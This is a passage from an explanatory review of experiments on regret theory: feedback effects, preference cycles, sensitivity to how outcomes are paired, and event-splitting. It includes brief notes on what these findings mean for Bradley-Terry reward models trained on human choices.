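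Students who could not revise their valuations as results came in valued the lottery with feedback slightly more than the one without, as regret theory predicts. Those who could revise them over 30 draws initially valued the lottery without feedback more, but the gap faded with experience. Araujo and colleagues attribute this initial preference to people's desire to learn how the lottery pays. In a repeated lottery without feedback, people have to enter to find out, while feedback lets them stay out and watch.

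The one-shot effect was also fragile. It disappeared when the experimenters assigned new random numbers in each round instead of letting students keep a ticket. In a preregistered experiment with a larger online sample, differences were close to zero on every comparison, but the original effects reappeared in a preregistered laboratory repeat. Araujo and colleagues suspect that online participants paid too little attention. Loewenfeld and Zheng found no effect of feedback in an experiment on how the outcomes of two lotteries are paired.

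### A change before the first result

Feedback gives people information as well as a reason to expect regret, so someone who gambles more after seeing a few results may have learned something about the odds. In *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026) tried to separate learning from anticipation by looking at the first choice, which people make before seeing any results.

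The researchers ran six experiments online and a seventh in a Paris laboratory, with 540 people in the final analysis. In the first four, participants chose between a sure number of points and a gamble that paid 40 or 60 points with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, and otherwise nothing. The sure amount was about 5% above or below the gamble's average value, so the researchers could tell whether feedback made people take more risks or made them better at picking the more valuable option. Participants faced 12 such problems, each ten times in a row with feedback and ten times in a row without. Without feedback, a question mark appeared in place of the result. The fifth and sixth experiments replaced the sure amount with a fairly safe gamble between two similar amounts.

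Participants saw only the result of the option they had chosen under partial feedback, and the results of both options under complete feedback. In four of the online experiments, they learned from a message at the start of each run of ten choices whether they would get feedback. In the other two, they had to find out from their first choice.

| Experiment | Alternative to the gamble | Feedback | Told in advance? | Odds of gambling multiplied by | Effect on the first choice? |
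|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sure amount | partial | no | 1.86 | no |
| 2 | sure amount | partial | yes | 2.06 | yes |
| 3 | sure amount | complete | no | 1.42 | no |
| 4 | sure amount | complete | yes | 1.97 | yes |
| 5 | safe gamble | partial | yes | 1.93 | yes |
| 6 | safe gamble | complete | yes | 1.59 | no |

Feedback increased gambling in every experiment, including the seventh, which used higher stakes and added losses. It did not help people pick the option with the higher average value, since they gambled more even when gambling was the worse choice. Across the complete-feedback experiments, the share of choices that went to the higher-value option fell by about two percentage points.

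In experiment 2, people who were told that they would get feedback gambled more from their first choice onwards. Experiment 1 was identical except that it didn't include this message, and the difference appeared only at the second choice, after participants had discovered that they were getting feedback. The increase was the same size whether the first result was zero or a prize, so learning from that result probably doesn't explain it.

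The odds that people would repeat a gamble were about 60% lower after a win than after a loss. Learning from results should have had the opposite effect, so these later choices did not look like learning either. The drop was largest for gambles with a 10% chance of winning and absent for those with a 90% chance. Nasioulas and colleagues attribute it to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a lucky result is less likely just after another one.

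This is strong evidence that people respond to the prospect of feedback before they receive any. Six of these experiments found sizeable effects using the same online recruitment platform as Araujo and colleagues, which makes the platform a less likely explanation for their null result. The researchers excluded inattentive participants, but the main results held when they included almost everyone. The timing evidence is less consistent for complete feedback, where regret should matter most. Both experiments that announced partial feedback found an effect on the first choice, but of the two that announced complete feedback, only experiment 4 did. In experiment 6, the effect began with the second choice.

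### Curiosity or regret

Regret aversion cannot explain why partial feedback increased gambling. Suppose Clara chooses between a sure 30 points and a 50% chance of 60. If she will see no results, she has no reason to prefer either. Under partial feedback, she sees the gamble's result only if she takes it. If she gambles, half the time she will see it lose and regret missing the sure 30, which lowers the gamble's value to her by an average of 45 points. If she takes the sure 30, she has nothing to regret. Regret aversion should therefore make her gamble less under partial feedback, but participants gambled more.

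Curiosity explains this better, because under partial feedback people who want to know how the gamble turns out have to choose it. It could also explain why students in Pittsburgh initially valued repeated lotteries more without feedback, since they had to enter to see the results.

Under complete feedback, people see both results whatever they choose, so curiosity gives them no reason to gamble. Nasioulas and colleagues propose that regret explains why complete feedback still increases gambling. They point out that the increase was larger when the gamble was more likely to win, while partial feedback had about the same effect at every probability. They found the same complete-feedback pattern in an earlier dataset of 446 people that Ido Erev and others collected, where gambling rose from 38% to 42% of choices once feedback began.

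But regret aversion as regret theory defines it, with a convex regret function Q, predicts the opposite pattern. The table shows Clara's average regret under complete feedback when the prize is 60 and the sure amount equals the gamble's average value.

| Chance of winning 60 | Sure amount | Regret if she takes the sure amount | Regret if she gambles | Predicted effect on gambling | Effect that researchers found |
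|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 29 | 3 | increase | almost none |
| 50% | 30 | 45 | 45 | none | increase |
| 90% | 54 | 3 | 29 | decrease | largest increase |

When the gamble has a 10% chance, the sure 6 could leave Clara 54 points behind, and she gambles to avoid that. When it has a 90% chance, the gamble could instead leave her 54 points behind. If money has linear value, any convex Q predicts an increase in the 10% case and a decrease in the 90% case. Using a more general theory, Gollier (2016) reached the related conclusion that regret aversion favours a risky option over a safe one most strongly when the risky option offers a small chance of a large gain.

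Nasioulas and colleagues propose a different kind of regret, in which an option becomes more attractive if it usually does better than the alternative, however small the difference. This resembles a concave Q, under which several small regrets outweigh one large regret of the same total. It explains why feedback made gambles with a 90% chance of winning more popular. By itself, though, it predicts that feedback will reduce gambling at 10%, where the sure amount usually does better. That happened in Erev's data but not in the new experiments. To explain the difference, they suggest that the advantage also depends on how large the usual winner's payoff is compared with the range of possible outcomes. A sure 6 is small next to a possible 60, so usually doing better adds little to its appeal. They added this after seeing the results, and it still needs to be tested on new choices.

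Somasundaram and Diecidue (2017), in *Regret theory and risk attitudes*, had already tested the standard prediction that regret-averse people seek risk when the chance of a gain is low and avoid it when the chance is high, and that feedback strengthens both tendencies. Most of their participants were regret-averse, but their attitudes to risk did not follow the prediction. Feedback also made people's attitudes to regret more extreme in both directions. With feedback, 14 participants had a concave Q, which indicates regret seeking, compared with 3 without it, so feedback reduced regret aversion in the group as a whole.

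There is therefore stronger evidence that expecting feedback changes people's choices than that people are trying to avoid regret. The best evidence for regret aversion comes from the 1996 experiments, where curiosity would have favored the opposite choice, and from the sealed lottery tickets. Even in those cases, people may not have been trying to protect themselves from a painful feeling. Ritov suggested that people who expect to learn both results are more inclined to compare the options state by state, while others are more likely to judge each option by itself. If so, expecting feedback could change how people think about a choice even if they don't anticipate regret.

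A developer who collects people's choices to train a reward model would see the same shift in them under either explanation. Deliberately varying the feedback could help a learner detect the shift, but would not by itself show whether regret, curiosity or a different way of comparing the options caused it.

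## Preference cycles that regret theory predicts

Experiments on feedback have trouble separating regret from curiosity and attention. Regret theory also predicts that, for some sets of three options, a regret-averse person will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Most theories of choice rule out such cycles. If people often chose this way, a reward model that gives each option a single score could not represent their choices.

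### Three options with the same odds

Suppose a random draw selects one of three equally likely states, and Clara knows what each option pays in each state.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Every option offers an equal chance of 10, 20 and 30, so people who consider only the odds will be indifferent between them. Clara compares the options one state at a time. If she takes A over B, she will be 20 ahead in state 1 and 10 behind in each of the other two. Her regret function, Q(d) = d + 0.1d², gives Q(20) = 60 and Q(10) = 20, so the large gap outweighs the two small ones by 60 to 40, and she chooses A. By the same reasoning, she chooses B over C and C over A.

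| Choice | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Total for the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 20 ahead | 10 behind | 10 behind | +6.7 |
| B or C | 10 behind | 20 ahead | 10 behind | +6.7 |
| C or A | 10 behind | 10 behind | 20 ahead | +6.7 |

If Q were linear, Clara would be indifferent among all three. If it were concave, she would cycle in the opposite direction, choosing B over A, C over B and A over C. An experimenter can therefore learn from a cycle's direction as well as its existence.

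A trader could take advantage of Clara's cycle. Suppose she owns A, and the trader offers to swap it for C for a fee of 1. After the fee, C would leave her 19 ahead in state 3 and 11 behind in each of the other states. The large gap still outweighs the two smaller ones, by 55.1 to 46.2, so she pays. She then pays 1 to swap C for B, and another 1 to swap B for A. She now owns A again but is 3 poorer. The trader could charge her up to about 1.79 per swap before she refused. This works only if Clara considers each swap by itself, and theorists disagree about whether being exploited this way would show that she is irrational.

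### Why one score per option cannot represent a cycle

To predict that Clara will usually choose A over B, B over C and C over A, a reward model would have to score each option above the next and the last above the first. No set of scores r can do this, because

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.

Each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the three differences cannot all be positive.

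According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), Bradley-Terry scores can fit choice probabilities exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle. This is because the Bradley-Terry rule sets the difference between two options' scores equal to the log odds of choosing the first, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing it. If Clara makes each of her preferred choices 80% of the time, the log odds are 1.39 for each pair and sum to 4.16, so no scores fit her choices exactly.

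The best available fit gives all three options the same score. Suppose Clara faces each pair equally often and follows her cycle on a share q of occasions. Writing d for the score difference on a pair, training maximises the sum over the three pairs of

q·d − ln(1 + e^d).

The three differences sum to zero, so the terms containing q cancel, and what remains is largest when every d is zero. The model will therefore predict an even split on every pair, however reliably Clara cycles.

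In this example, equal scores happen to match Clara's values, since each option is worth 20 to her on average. The learner does worse with less complete data. If it is trained only on her choices between A and B and between B and C, it can fit them perfectly by scoring A above B and B above C. It will then predict that she chooses A over C 94% of the time, when she actually chooses C 80% of the time.

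Some statistical models allow for cycles. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) splits each comparison into a part based on a single score for each option and a cyclic part. Such a model could represent Clara's choices, but it would not show that regret caused them, because Herweg and Müller's proof implies that extra attention to large gaps would produce the same cycle.

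### The first experiments

The preference reversals described earlier are closely related to cycles. Clara chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one. A sure 35 lies between her two prices, so she would choose the safe bet over the risky bet, the 35 over the safe bet, and the risky bet over the 35, which is a cycle. Reversals in real people are harder to interpret, because people may think differently when they set a price than when they choose. Experimenters' methods for eliciting prices may also distort the answers.

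Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, avoided these problems by asking only for choices. They gave each of 200 people 20 pairs of options, 15 of which came from five sets of three. In one set, the payoff depended on a numbered ticket in a sealed envelope.

| | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £18 | 0 | 0 |
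| B | £8 | £8 | 0 |
| C | £4 | £4 | £4 |

Regret aversion can lead people to choose B over A, C over B and A over C, but never to choose in the opposite cycle. On tickets 1 to 30, A's lead over C counts for more than A's lead over B and B's lead over C combined. On tickets 31 to 60, B's lead over A counts for more than B's lead over C and C's lead over A combined. These two large leads favour choosing A over C and B over A, as in the predicted cycle, and the leads on the remaining tickets cancel out.

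The experimenters tried to discourage careless answers. They usually printed the three choices from a set on the same sheet. People could read all 20 questions before answering and revise their answers afterwards. A die roll then determined which choice each person would play for real money.

People's choices formed a cycle in 204 of 1,000 cases, and 169 of those cycles ran in the predicted direction. The share of people who cycled ranged from 14% to 29% across the ten sets. In every set the predicted cycle was more common than its opposite, and the difference was significant in seven. Of the 200 people, 98 cycled only in the predicted direction and 19 only in the opposite one.

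Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices*, found the same imbalance when they repeated the experiments, again with a cycle rate of about 20%. They ruled out an explanation based on event-splitting, the tendency to give an outcome more weight when its event appears as two sub-events. Cycles were more frequent and more lopsided when people saw the options in a table of states, like the one above, than when they read a separate description of each option. This fits regret theory, because a table makes it easy to compare options state by state. It also suggests the cycles depend partly on how the experimenter presents the choice.

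### Could mistakes produce the cycles?

People often give different answers when they face the same choice twice, so some of their apparent cycles must be mistakes. Loomes and colleagues expected mistakes to produce cycles in both directions equally often. If so, mistakes could not explain why one direction was more common, but whether that expectation holds depends on the kind of noise.

Suppose someone really ranks A above B and B above C, but makes a mistake on 20% of choices. A mistake on only the choice between A and C produces one cycle, with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8%. The opposite cycle requires mistakes on the other two choices and has a probability of 3.2%. This person would seem to cycle 16% of the time, and four times as often in one direction as in the other.

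Under the Bradley-Terry rule, by contrast, mistakes are rarer when the options are further apart in value. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) explains that the rule makes cycles in both directions equally likely. A person whose ranking changes from one choice to the next can produce an even greater imbalance between the two directions than one who makes mistakes. The psychologist Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued that such changes could account for earlier evidence of cycles. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) discusses a standard example in which a person is equally likely to have the ranking A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B at each choice. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C and two put C above A.

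| Source of the noise | Cycle in one direction | Cycle in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking, 20% mistakes on every choice | 12.8% | 3.2% |
| Fixed ranking, Bradley-Terry noise with 20% mistakes between neighbours | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Ranking that changes between choices | 29.6% | 3.7% |

Such explanations could account for the 1991 results. In 796 cases, people's three answers were transitive. Changing one answer would have turned 577 of these into the predicted cycle and 219 into the opposite one, so random mistakes would probably have favoured the predicted direction even if nobody was regret-averse. If each person had a fixed ranking and was equally likely to err on every choice, the predicted cycle could appear in at most 14.8% of cases on average, slightly less than the 16.9% observed. But mistakes could explain the whole pattern if they were more common on some choices than on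 others. Sopher and Gigliotti (1993), in *Intransitive cycles*, estimated error rates from new experiments and found that a model with only transitive preferences and mistakes fitted as well as one that allowed real cycles.

Experimenters can measure mistakes directly by asking each question twice. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky decision making*, describe the "true and error" model, which uses people's reversals to estimate a separate error rate for each choice. If the error rate is 20% for every choice, a person will give two different answers to the same question 32% of the time. Someone with a fixed transitive ranking will show the more likely of the two possible false cycles in both rounds 1.6% of the time, while someone whose real preferences cycle will repeat their cycle 26% of the time. The model assumes that people's real preferences stay the same between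 rounds and that their mistakes are independent.

Birnbaum and Schmidt (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of Violations of Transitivity in Choice under Uncertainty*, used this method to look for the cycles that regret theory predicts. Very few people repeated a cycle, and they concluded that they could retain the hypothesis of transitive preferences. Birnbaum and colleagues cite a later experiment with the same result. It used options on which people must cycle, according to a general model that includes regret theory.

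Birnbaum (2020) found more evidence of cycles in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*. David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna had designed 11 sets of three gambles to detect people who choose whichever gamble is more likely to pay more, a habit that would produce the opposite cycle to regret aversion. In three of the sets, many of the 100 participants instead showed the cycle consistent with regret. For example, when the set contained a sure £10, a gamble with equally likely payoffs of £15, £15 and £3, and another with payoffs of £27, £5 and £5, 26 people showed the regret-consistent cycle in both rounds and nobody showed the opposite cycle in both. Birnbaum estimated that, averaged over all 11 sets, 18% of people really had the regret-consistent cycle.

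These cycles may not have come from regret. Butler and Pogrebna seem to have always shown the payoffs in the same positions, so their data cannot be used to test whether people were comparing the gambles state by state. Participants also ranked the three gambles between rounds, and in the set with the most cycles, many people who cycled in the first round did not cycle in the second.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times to look for real cycles. People tend to decide slowly when they are close to indifferent, which is also when noise is most likely to reverse their choice. If someone chooses A more often than B among the decisions made within every possible time limit, the researchers can infer a preference for A without assuming a particular kind of noise. They applied this method to two earlier experiments, in which 60 and 30 participants had made the same choices many times.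 Among the loops of options for which they could infer every preference, an average of 19% in one experiment and 14% in the other were real cycles.

Some people do have cyclical preferences, but neither experiment was designed to test for regret. In the most common cycles, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize. Loomes and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 1991. Regret aversion could produce it, but so could other ways of comparing prizes and probabilities.

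### Options built for each person

Most of these experiments gave everyone the same options, which is a weak test if people differ. Clara, for example, is regret-averse but would not cycle on the set with the £18 prize, because she would choose A over B, B over C, and A over C. A researcher who saw few cycles could suppose that the payoffs were wrong for producing them in most people.

Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, dealt with this by measuring each person's preferences first. They paid 54 students in Rotterdam €10 each and gave each a one-in-ten chance of playing one of their choices for real. They excluded four students whose repeated answers suggested confusion.

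The researchers first found amounts of money that were equally spaced in each student's choiceless utility. They used the trade-off method, which measures utility without assuming that people ignore regret. The amounts started at €20 and rose in five steps to averages of €33, €46, €61, €76 and €90. The researchers then measured each student's regret function, which was convex for 35 of the remaining 50 students and concave for the other 15.

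They used each student's own steps to build 14 sets of three options. The table shows one set, with average amounts in brackets.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | step 4 (€76) | step 4 (€76) | step 2 (€46) |
| B | step 2 (€46) | step 5 (€90) | step 3 (€61) |
| C | step 3 (€61) | step 3 (€61) | step 4 (€76) |

Here A is two steps ahead of B in one state and one step behind in each of the others, as in Clara's cycle. B compares with C in the same way, and so does C with A. Regret theory predicts that the student will choose A over B, B over C and C over A for any convex Q, and the opposite for any concave Q. The researchers always showed the same number of states for each option, so event-splitting could not affect the result.

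In each set, between 6% and 20% of students cycled. Averaged over the 14 sets, 4% made the cycle that a convex Q predicts and 6.4% made the opposite one. Students with a more convex Q did not make the predicted cycle more often. Among the students whose Q was most clearly curved, the direction of their cycles tended to match its shape, but none cycled in more than three of the 14 sets.

Baillon and colleagues simulated 120,000 people who followed regret theory, with various utility functions, regret functions and error rates, to find out how many cycles their experiment should have produced if the theory were right. They put the simulated people through the whole experiment, so errors could affect the measurements as well as the final choices. Cycles always appeared in more than 25% of cases, and in about 50% under the more realistic assumptions. In nearly all the simulations, most cycles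 ran in the predicted direction.

A weaker regret effect would not explain this gap. All three options in each set have the same expected choiceless utility, so a student with an almost linear Q would be nearly indifferent and choose almost at random. Three random choices form a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are cycles. The students cycled only about 10% of the time, so they must have ranked the options for reasons that regret theory leaves out.

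Mistakes could explain the cycles that did appear. Someone with a fixed ranking who is equally likely to err on every choice will cycle half as often as they change their answer to a repeated question. The students changed 27% of their answers when the researchers repeated choices from these sets, so mistakes alone would produce cycles about 13.5% of the time.

Baillon and colleagues suggest that regret theory fails because it treats each state separately. In regret theory, a payoff's weight can depend on what the other option would pay in the same state, but not on the other payoffs within the same option. In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed in 1979, people value each option by itself, and a payoff's weight depends on its probability and its rank among the option's other payoffs. Because each option has its own value, preferences cannot cycle.

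Prospect theory can also explain the results that looked like evidence of a convex Q. On average, students thought that a one-in-four chance of an extra €23 made up for losing a three-in-four chance of an extra €15. By expected value, it should have taken about €44. Under regret theory, the larger gap carried extra weight, while under prospect theory, students overweighted the one-in-four chance. When the researchers used the prospect theory interpretation to predict choices in the 14 sets, it did better than regret theory, but they could still reject the hypothesis that most students made the choice it predicted in every case where its prediction was clear.

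The researchers also considered an explanation of their results that would be less damaging to regret theory. They had measured utility and regret using options with two payoffs, but tested for cycles using options with three. These harder choices might have led students to fall back on simple rules. The researchers added that people may still compare options in ways that regret theory does not describe, for example by using one option as a reference point for judging the other.

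### Regret without a cycle

The shortage of cycles is strong evidence against regret theory as a complete account of how people choose, but weaker evidence that regret has no effect on choices. A person who chooses mostly by something else, such as how they weight probabilities, might still be swayed by regret when a decision is close. Rare cycles also don't prove that people have a stable ranking. Rubinstein and Segal analyse people who instead choose by a random procedure. In one version, where someone else controls the order of the comparisons, the chance of a cycle is at most 9.1% for lotteries with up to three outcomes.

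Even someone who follows regret theory exactly will cycle only if the three options are close in value. Suppose every payoff of A in Clara's first example goes up by 2. She now chooses A over C, because C's lead of 18 in one state no longer outweighs its shortfalls of 12 in each of the other two. Her choices form an ordinary ranking, with A first, B second and C last. She still chooses B over C, but only because of regret, since both are worth 20 to her on average. A reward model could easily reproduce this ranking, and would then score B above C.

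*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* makes a similar point about other influences on choice. If people habitually favour concise answers, Bradley-Terry scores can represent that habit perfectly, even though it is not part of what people value when they think about the answers. A developer who found no cycles in a set of human comparisons would still not know whether regret had shifted the scores.

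## Does it matter how the outcomes of two options are paired?

Testing for a cycle takes three choices, and a mistake in any of them can create a cycle or hide one. A single choice can test the same part of regret theory. Clara chose A over B even though all three options in her cycle were the same lottery, an equal chance of 10, 20 and 30, with the prizes attached to different states.

Economists call this correlation sensitivity. A person's choice between two lotteries depends on how their outcomes line up across states, as well as on each lottery's own odds. Expected utility theory and prospect theory both rule this out, because in both, people value each lottery by itself. An investor who buys two stocks also cares whether they fall together, but that is because it changes the odds for the whole portfolio. Clara takes only one lottery, and her odds are the same whatever the other one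 does.

### Why pairing and cycles go together

Lanzani's *Correlation Made Simple* (2022) studies a family of models that includes both regret theory and salience theory. As in the 1987 version of regret theory, a function φ(x, y) assigns a number to the two options' payoffs in each state, and swapping the payoffs only changes its sign. The person chooses the first option if the sum of p · φ(x, y) over the states is positive, where p is each state's probability. Lanzani proved that if such a person's preferences are also transitive, they follow expected utility theory.

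A short calculation shows why. Take three outcomes, h > m > l, and three equally likely states. If A pays h, m and l, and B pays l, h and m, the total for A is

1/3 · [φ(h, l) − φ(h, m) − φ(m, l)].

If the bracket is positive, the person chooses A over B although A and B have identical odds. Shifting B's outcomes by one more state gives C, and the person also chooses B over C and C over A, which completes a cycle. A negative bracket produces the opposite cycle. If the bracket is zero for all outcomes, φ(x, y) splits into u(x) − u(y), so the total is a difference in expected utility and the pairing doesn't matter. Within this family, then, a person's choices are free of cycles exactly when they don't depend on pairing. Loewenfeld's doctoral thesis, *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* (2024), uses the sign of the bracket to sort people into three types.

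A convex regret function Q makes the bracket positive whatever the person's utility for money, so an experimenter can run the test by offering everyone the same two lotteries, without first measuring anyone's utility.

The result does not extend to every model of choice. The HKUST economics webinar *Axiomatizing Correlation Preference* describes a model with a weaker independence condition, meaning a weaker limit on how preferences respond to mixing lotteries. When pairing doesn't matter, that model can reduce to Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear theory, which still allows cycles. The cycles that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found could therefore come from people who ignore how outcomes are paired.

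### One more column in the table

Researchers began testing for pairing effects in the 1980s. In *Probability and Juxtaposition Effects*, for example, Starmer and Sugden (1989) tested whether pairing or probability caused the common ratio effect. Several experiments of this kind seemed to support regret theory. However, re-pairing the outcomes of two lotteries often changes the number of columns an experimenter needs to display them.

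The table shows three displays of a choice between a 45% chance of 11 and a 55% chance of 7. Each cell gives the payoff of the riskier lottery first.

| Display | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes never coincide | 45%: 11 or 0 | 55%: 0 or 7 | |
| Prizes never coincide, one event split | 45%: 11 or 0 | 10%: 0 or 7 | 45%: 0 or 7 |
| Prizes overlap | 45%: 11 or 7 | 10%: 0 or 7 | 45%: 0 or 0 |

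Regret aversion should make the riskier lottery less attractive in the bottom row than in the top row, because someone who turns it down can no longer end up 11 behind. But the bottom row also shows the 7 in two columns instead of one. The event-splitting effect could give the 7 extra weight and make the safer lottery more popular even if nobody felt regret. The middle row separates the two explanations because it differs from the top row only in the split and from the bottom row only in the pairing.

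Starmer and Sugden (1993), in *Testing for juxtaposition and event-splitting effects*, tested the two effects separately. Splitting an event changed people's choices substantially even when the pairing stayed the same. When the split was held constant, changing the pairing still tended to move choices in the direction regret theory predicts, but the effect was much weaker and no longer statistically significant. Starmer and Sugden concluded that event-splitting largely explained the earlier results, including their own, and credited Stephen Davies with first suggesting this explanation. Humphrey (1995), in *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?*, reached the same conclusion in a new experiment.

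These experiments could easily have missed a real pairing effect. Clara's total for the riskier lottery falls from +3.85 when the prizes never coincide to +1.33 when they overlap. That is a drop of about two-thirds, but she chooses the riskier lottery both times, so an experimenter would record no effect. Loewenfeld points out that, in general, a strong preference for one lottery's odds can hide a person's sensitivity to pairing. Starmer and Sugden themselves thought pairing effects might show up more clearly in other problems.

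### The same flaw in tests of salience theory

Salience theory, in which large gaps between paired outcomes attract attention, revived interest in pairing. Part of its appeal came from the Allais paradox. Lanzani (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Salience Theory*, cites evidence that few people switch their choice between the two Allais problems if the experimenter makes clear that both options pay the common prize in the same state. Regret theory and salience theory can explain why this pairing matters, but prospect theory cannot.

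Event-splitting can do the same. In *Salience or event-splitting?*, Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024) noticed that recent experiments on salience theory had changed the number of columns in the display along with the pairing. They repeated parts of those experiments with 296 students in Beijing. About half the students saw the usual displays, which had three columns when a single draw settled both lotteries and four when separate draws did. The others always saw five columns, as in this version of the second Allais problem.

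| | 11% | 22% | 44% | 22% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier lottery | 125 | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safer lottery, single draw | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Safer lottery, separate draws | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |

Every payoff fills the same number of columns in both versions, so only the pairing changes. Over three sets of payoffs, separate draws changed the frequency of the Allais pattern by an average of −1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero. The usual displays added 34 points to that. The pairing alone raised the frequency by 11 points in one set and lowered it by 14 in another. Both changes were statistically significant, but neither theory predicts a drop. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* describes a separate experiment in which splitting the outcomes eliminated the paradox.

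Loewenfeld and Zheng also repeated an experiment by Dertwinkel-Kalt and Köster, who had used lotteries with equal averages and equal variances. In one pair, the first lottery has a 64% chance of paying 135 and otherwise pays 60, while the second has a 64% chance of paying 81 and otherwise pays 156. Salience theory predicts that more people will choose the second lottery when its 156 coincides with the first lottery's 60. Among students who saw the usual displays, this pairing instead reduced the share choosing that type of lottery from 56% to 42% across three such pairs. With the number of columns held constant, the share fell only from 53% to 51%. Event-splitting cannot explain the 14-point drop, because it should have raised the share.

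### Two lotteries with identical odds

To avoid the weaknesses of the earlier tests, Loewenfeld and Zheng used pairs of lotteries with the same odds in *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (*International Economic Review*, May 2026). The figures below come from the version in Loewenfeld's thesis, which reaches the same conclusions.

In one problem, a wheel of fortune selected one of three equally likely states. One lottery paid 101, 53 and 0 in these states, and the other paid 0, 101 and 53. The first lottery is 101 ahead in one state, while the second is about 50 ahead in each of the other two. A person with a convex Q will choose the first, and a person with a concave Q will choose the second. Both lotteries offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities, so anyone who considers only these will be indifferent and should choose each lottery about half the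 time.

The researchers ran one experiment with students in a Beijing laboratory and two online with a broader sample, and collected more than 18,000 choices. The thesis gives 919 as the total number of participants, which seems to include 18 people the researchers excluded from the first two experiments. Without them the total is 901.

In the standard display, participants chose the lottery with the big lead 48.1% of the time in the laboratory, 45.1% in the first online experiment and 39.0% in the second. The laboratory result is close to chance, but both online results are clearly below 50%. The effect is small and is the opposite of what regret theory predicts. It seemed strongest for lotteries with six states, such as a pair where one lottery was 90 ahead in one state and 18 behind in each of the other five.

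Some people gave up money to choose the lottery that won more often. In the second online experiment, the researchers sometimes added a bonus to every payoff of one lottery, worth between 2% and 18% of its average value, so that lottery was better by any reasonable standard. People turned down the better lottery 15% of the time when it also won more often, and 27% of the time when it won less often but by a larger amount.

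The researchers then used latent class analysis to sort the 467 participants in that experiment into groups with similar patterns of choice. Averaged over three displays, 49% were insensitive to pairing and almost always took the better lottery when there was one. Another 17% consistently favoured the lottery that won more often, choosing it 77% of the time when the odds were identical and 67% of the time when the other lottery had the bonus. A further 21% leaned the same way more weakly, and 13% seemed to choose at random. None of the four groups behaved as regret theory predicts. When the researchers allowed for seven groups, one leaned in that direction, but it contained only 1.4% of participants.

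### Comparing columns or comparing states

The three displays tested whether people were thinking about what they might miss or comparing the numbers next to each other. In the standard display, the payoffs in each column belonged to the same state. A second display kept the numbers in place but changed their states so that both lotteries paid the same amount on every spin. A third put equal payoffs side by side, but the lotteries still paid different amounts on each spin. Participants had to match colours on the wheel to work out which payoffs went together.

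| | Standard display | Unequal numbers side by side, equal payoffs on every spin | Equal numbers side by side, unequal payoffs on every spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices of the lottery that regret aversion favours | 39.0% | 46.1% | 43.3% |
| People insensitive to pairing | 34% | 64% | 51% |
| People who strongly favour the more frequent winner | 19% | 9% | 22% |
| People who weakly favour it | 32% | 16% | 15% |
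| People who seem to choose at random | 16% | 11% | 13% |

Part of the effect persisted when both lotteries always paid the same, so that part had nothing to do with forgone outcomes. People with strong preferences were more common when the lotteries could pay different amounts, even if they had to search for the matching states, which suggests that some of them did care about the comparison. Insensitivity also depended on the display. In the standard display, only a third of people were insensitive, while about half leaned towards the more frequent winner.

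The first two experiments also varied feedback by telling participants immediately, for some choices, what their lottery had paid. This made almost no difference to how often they chose the big-lead lottery (95% confidence interval −3.7 to +2.4 percentage points). Loewenfeld and Zheng do not treat this as good evidence against regret, because participants always learned at the end the result of the choice that counted for payment. In a three-state problem, they could also work out from their own outcome what the other lottery had paid. In the example above, someone who got 101 from the big-lead lottery knew that the other had paid nothing. In the 1996 feedback experiments, by contrast, people could avoid learning what one gamble had paid by choosing the other.

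### Several small regrets or more frequent wins

Other experiments have also found a preference for the more frequent winner. In a pilot experiment, 52 students at another Chinese university chose the big-lead lottery only 26% of the time. In Toulouse, 144 students chose between two six-state lotteries, one of which had better odds. When that lottery was also ahead in most states, 87% chose it, compared with 59% when it was behind in most. Nasioulas and colleagues similarly propose that feedback makes people favour whichever option usually does better.

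A concave Q could explain these choices, but people might also be counting the states in which each lottery wins. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter could offer a lottery that beats the alternative by 100 in one state and loses by 10 in each of two others. Someone whose Q is the square root of the gap would take it, because √100 = 10 is more than 2 × √10 ≈ 6.3, but someone who counts wins would refuse it because it loses in two of the three states. In October 2024, Loewenfeld and Zheng completed an experiment, registered as *Correlation sensitivity*, to compare the two explanations.

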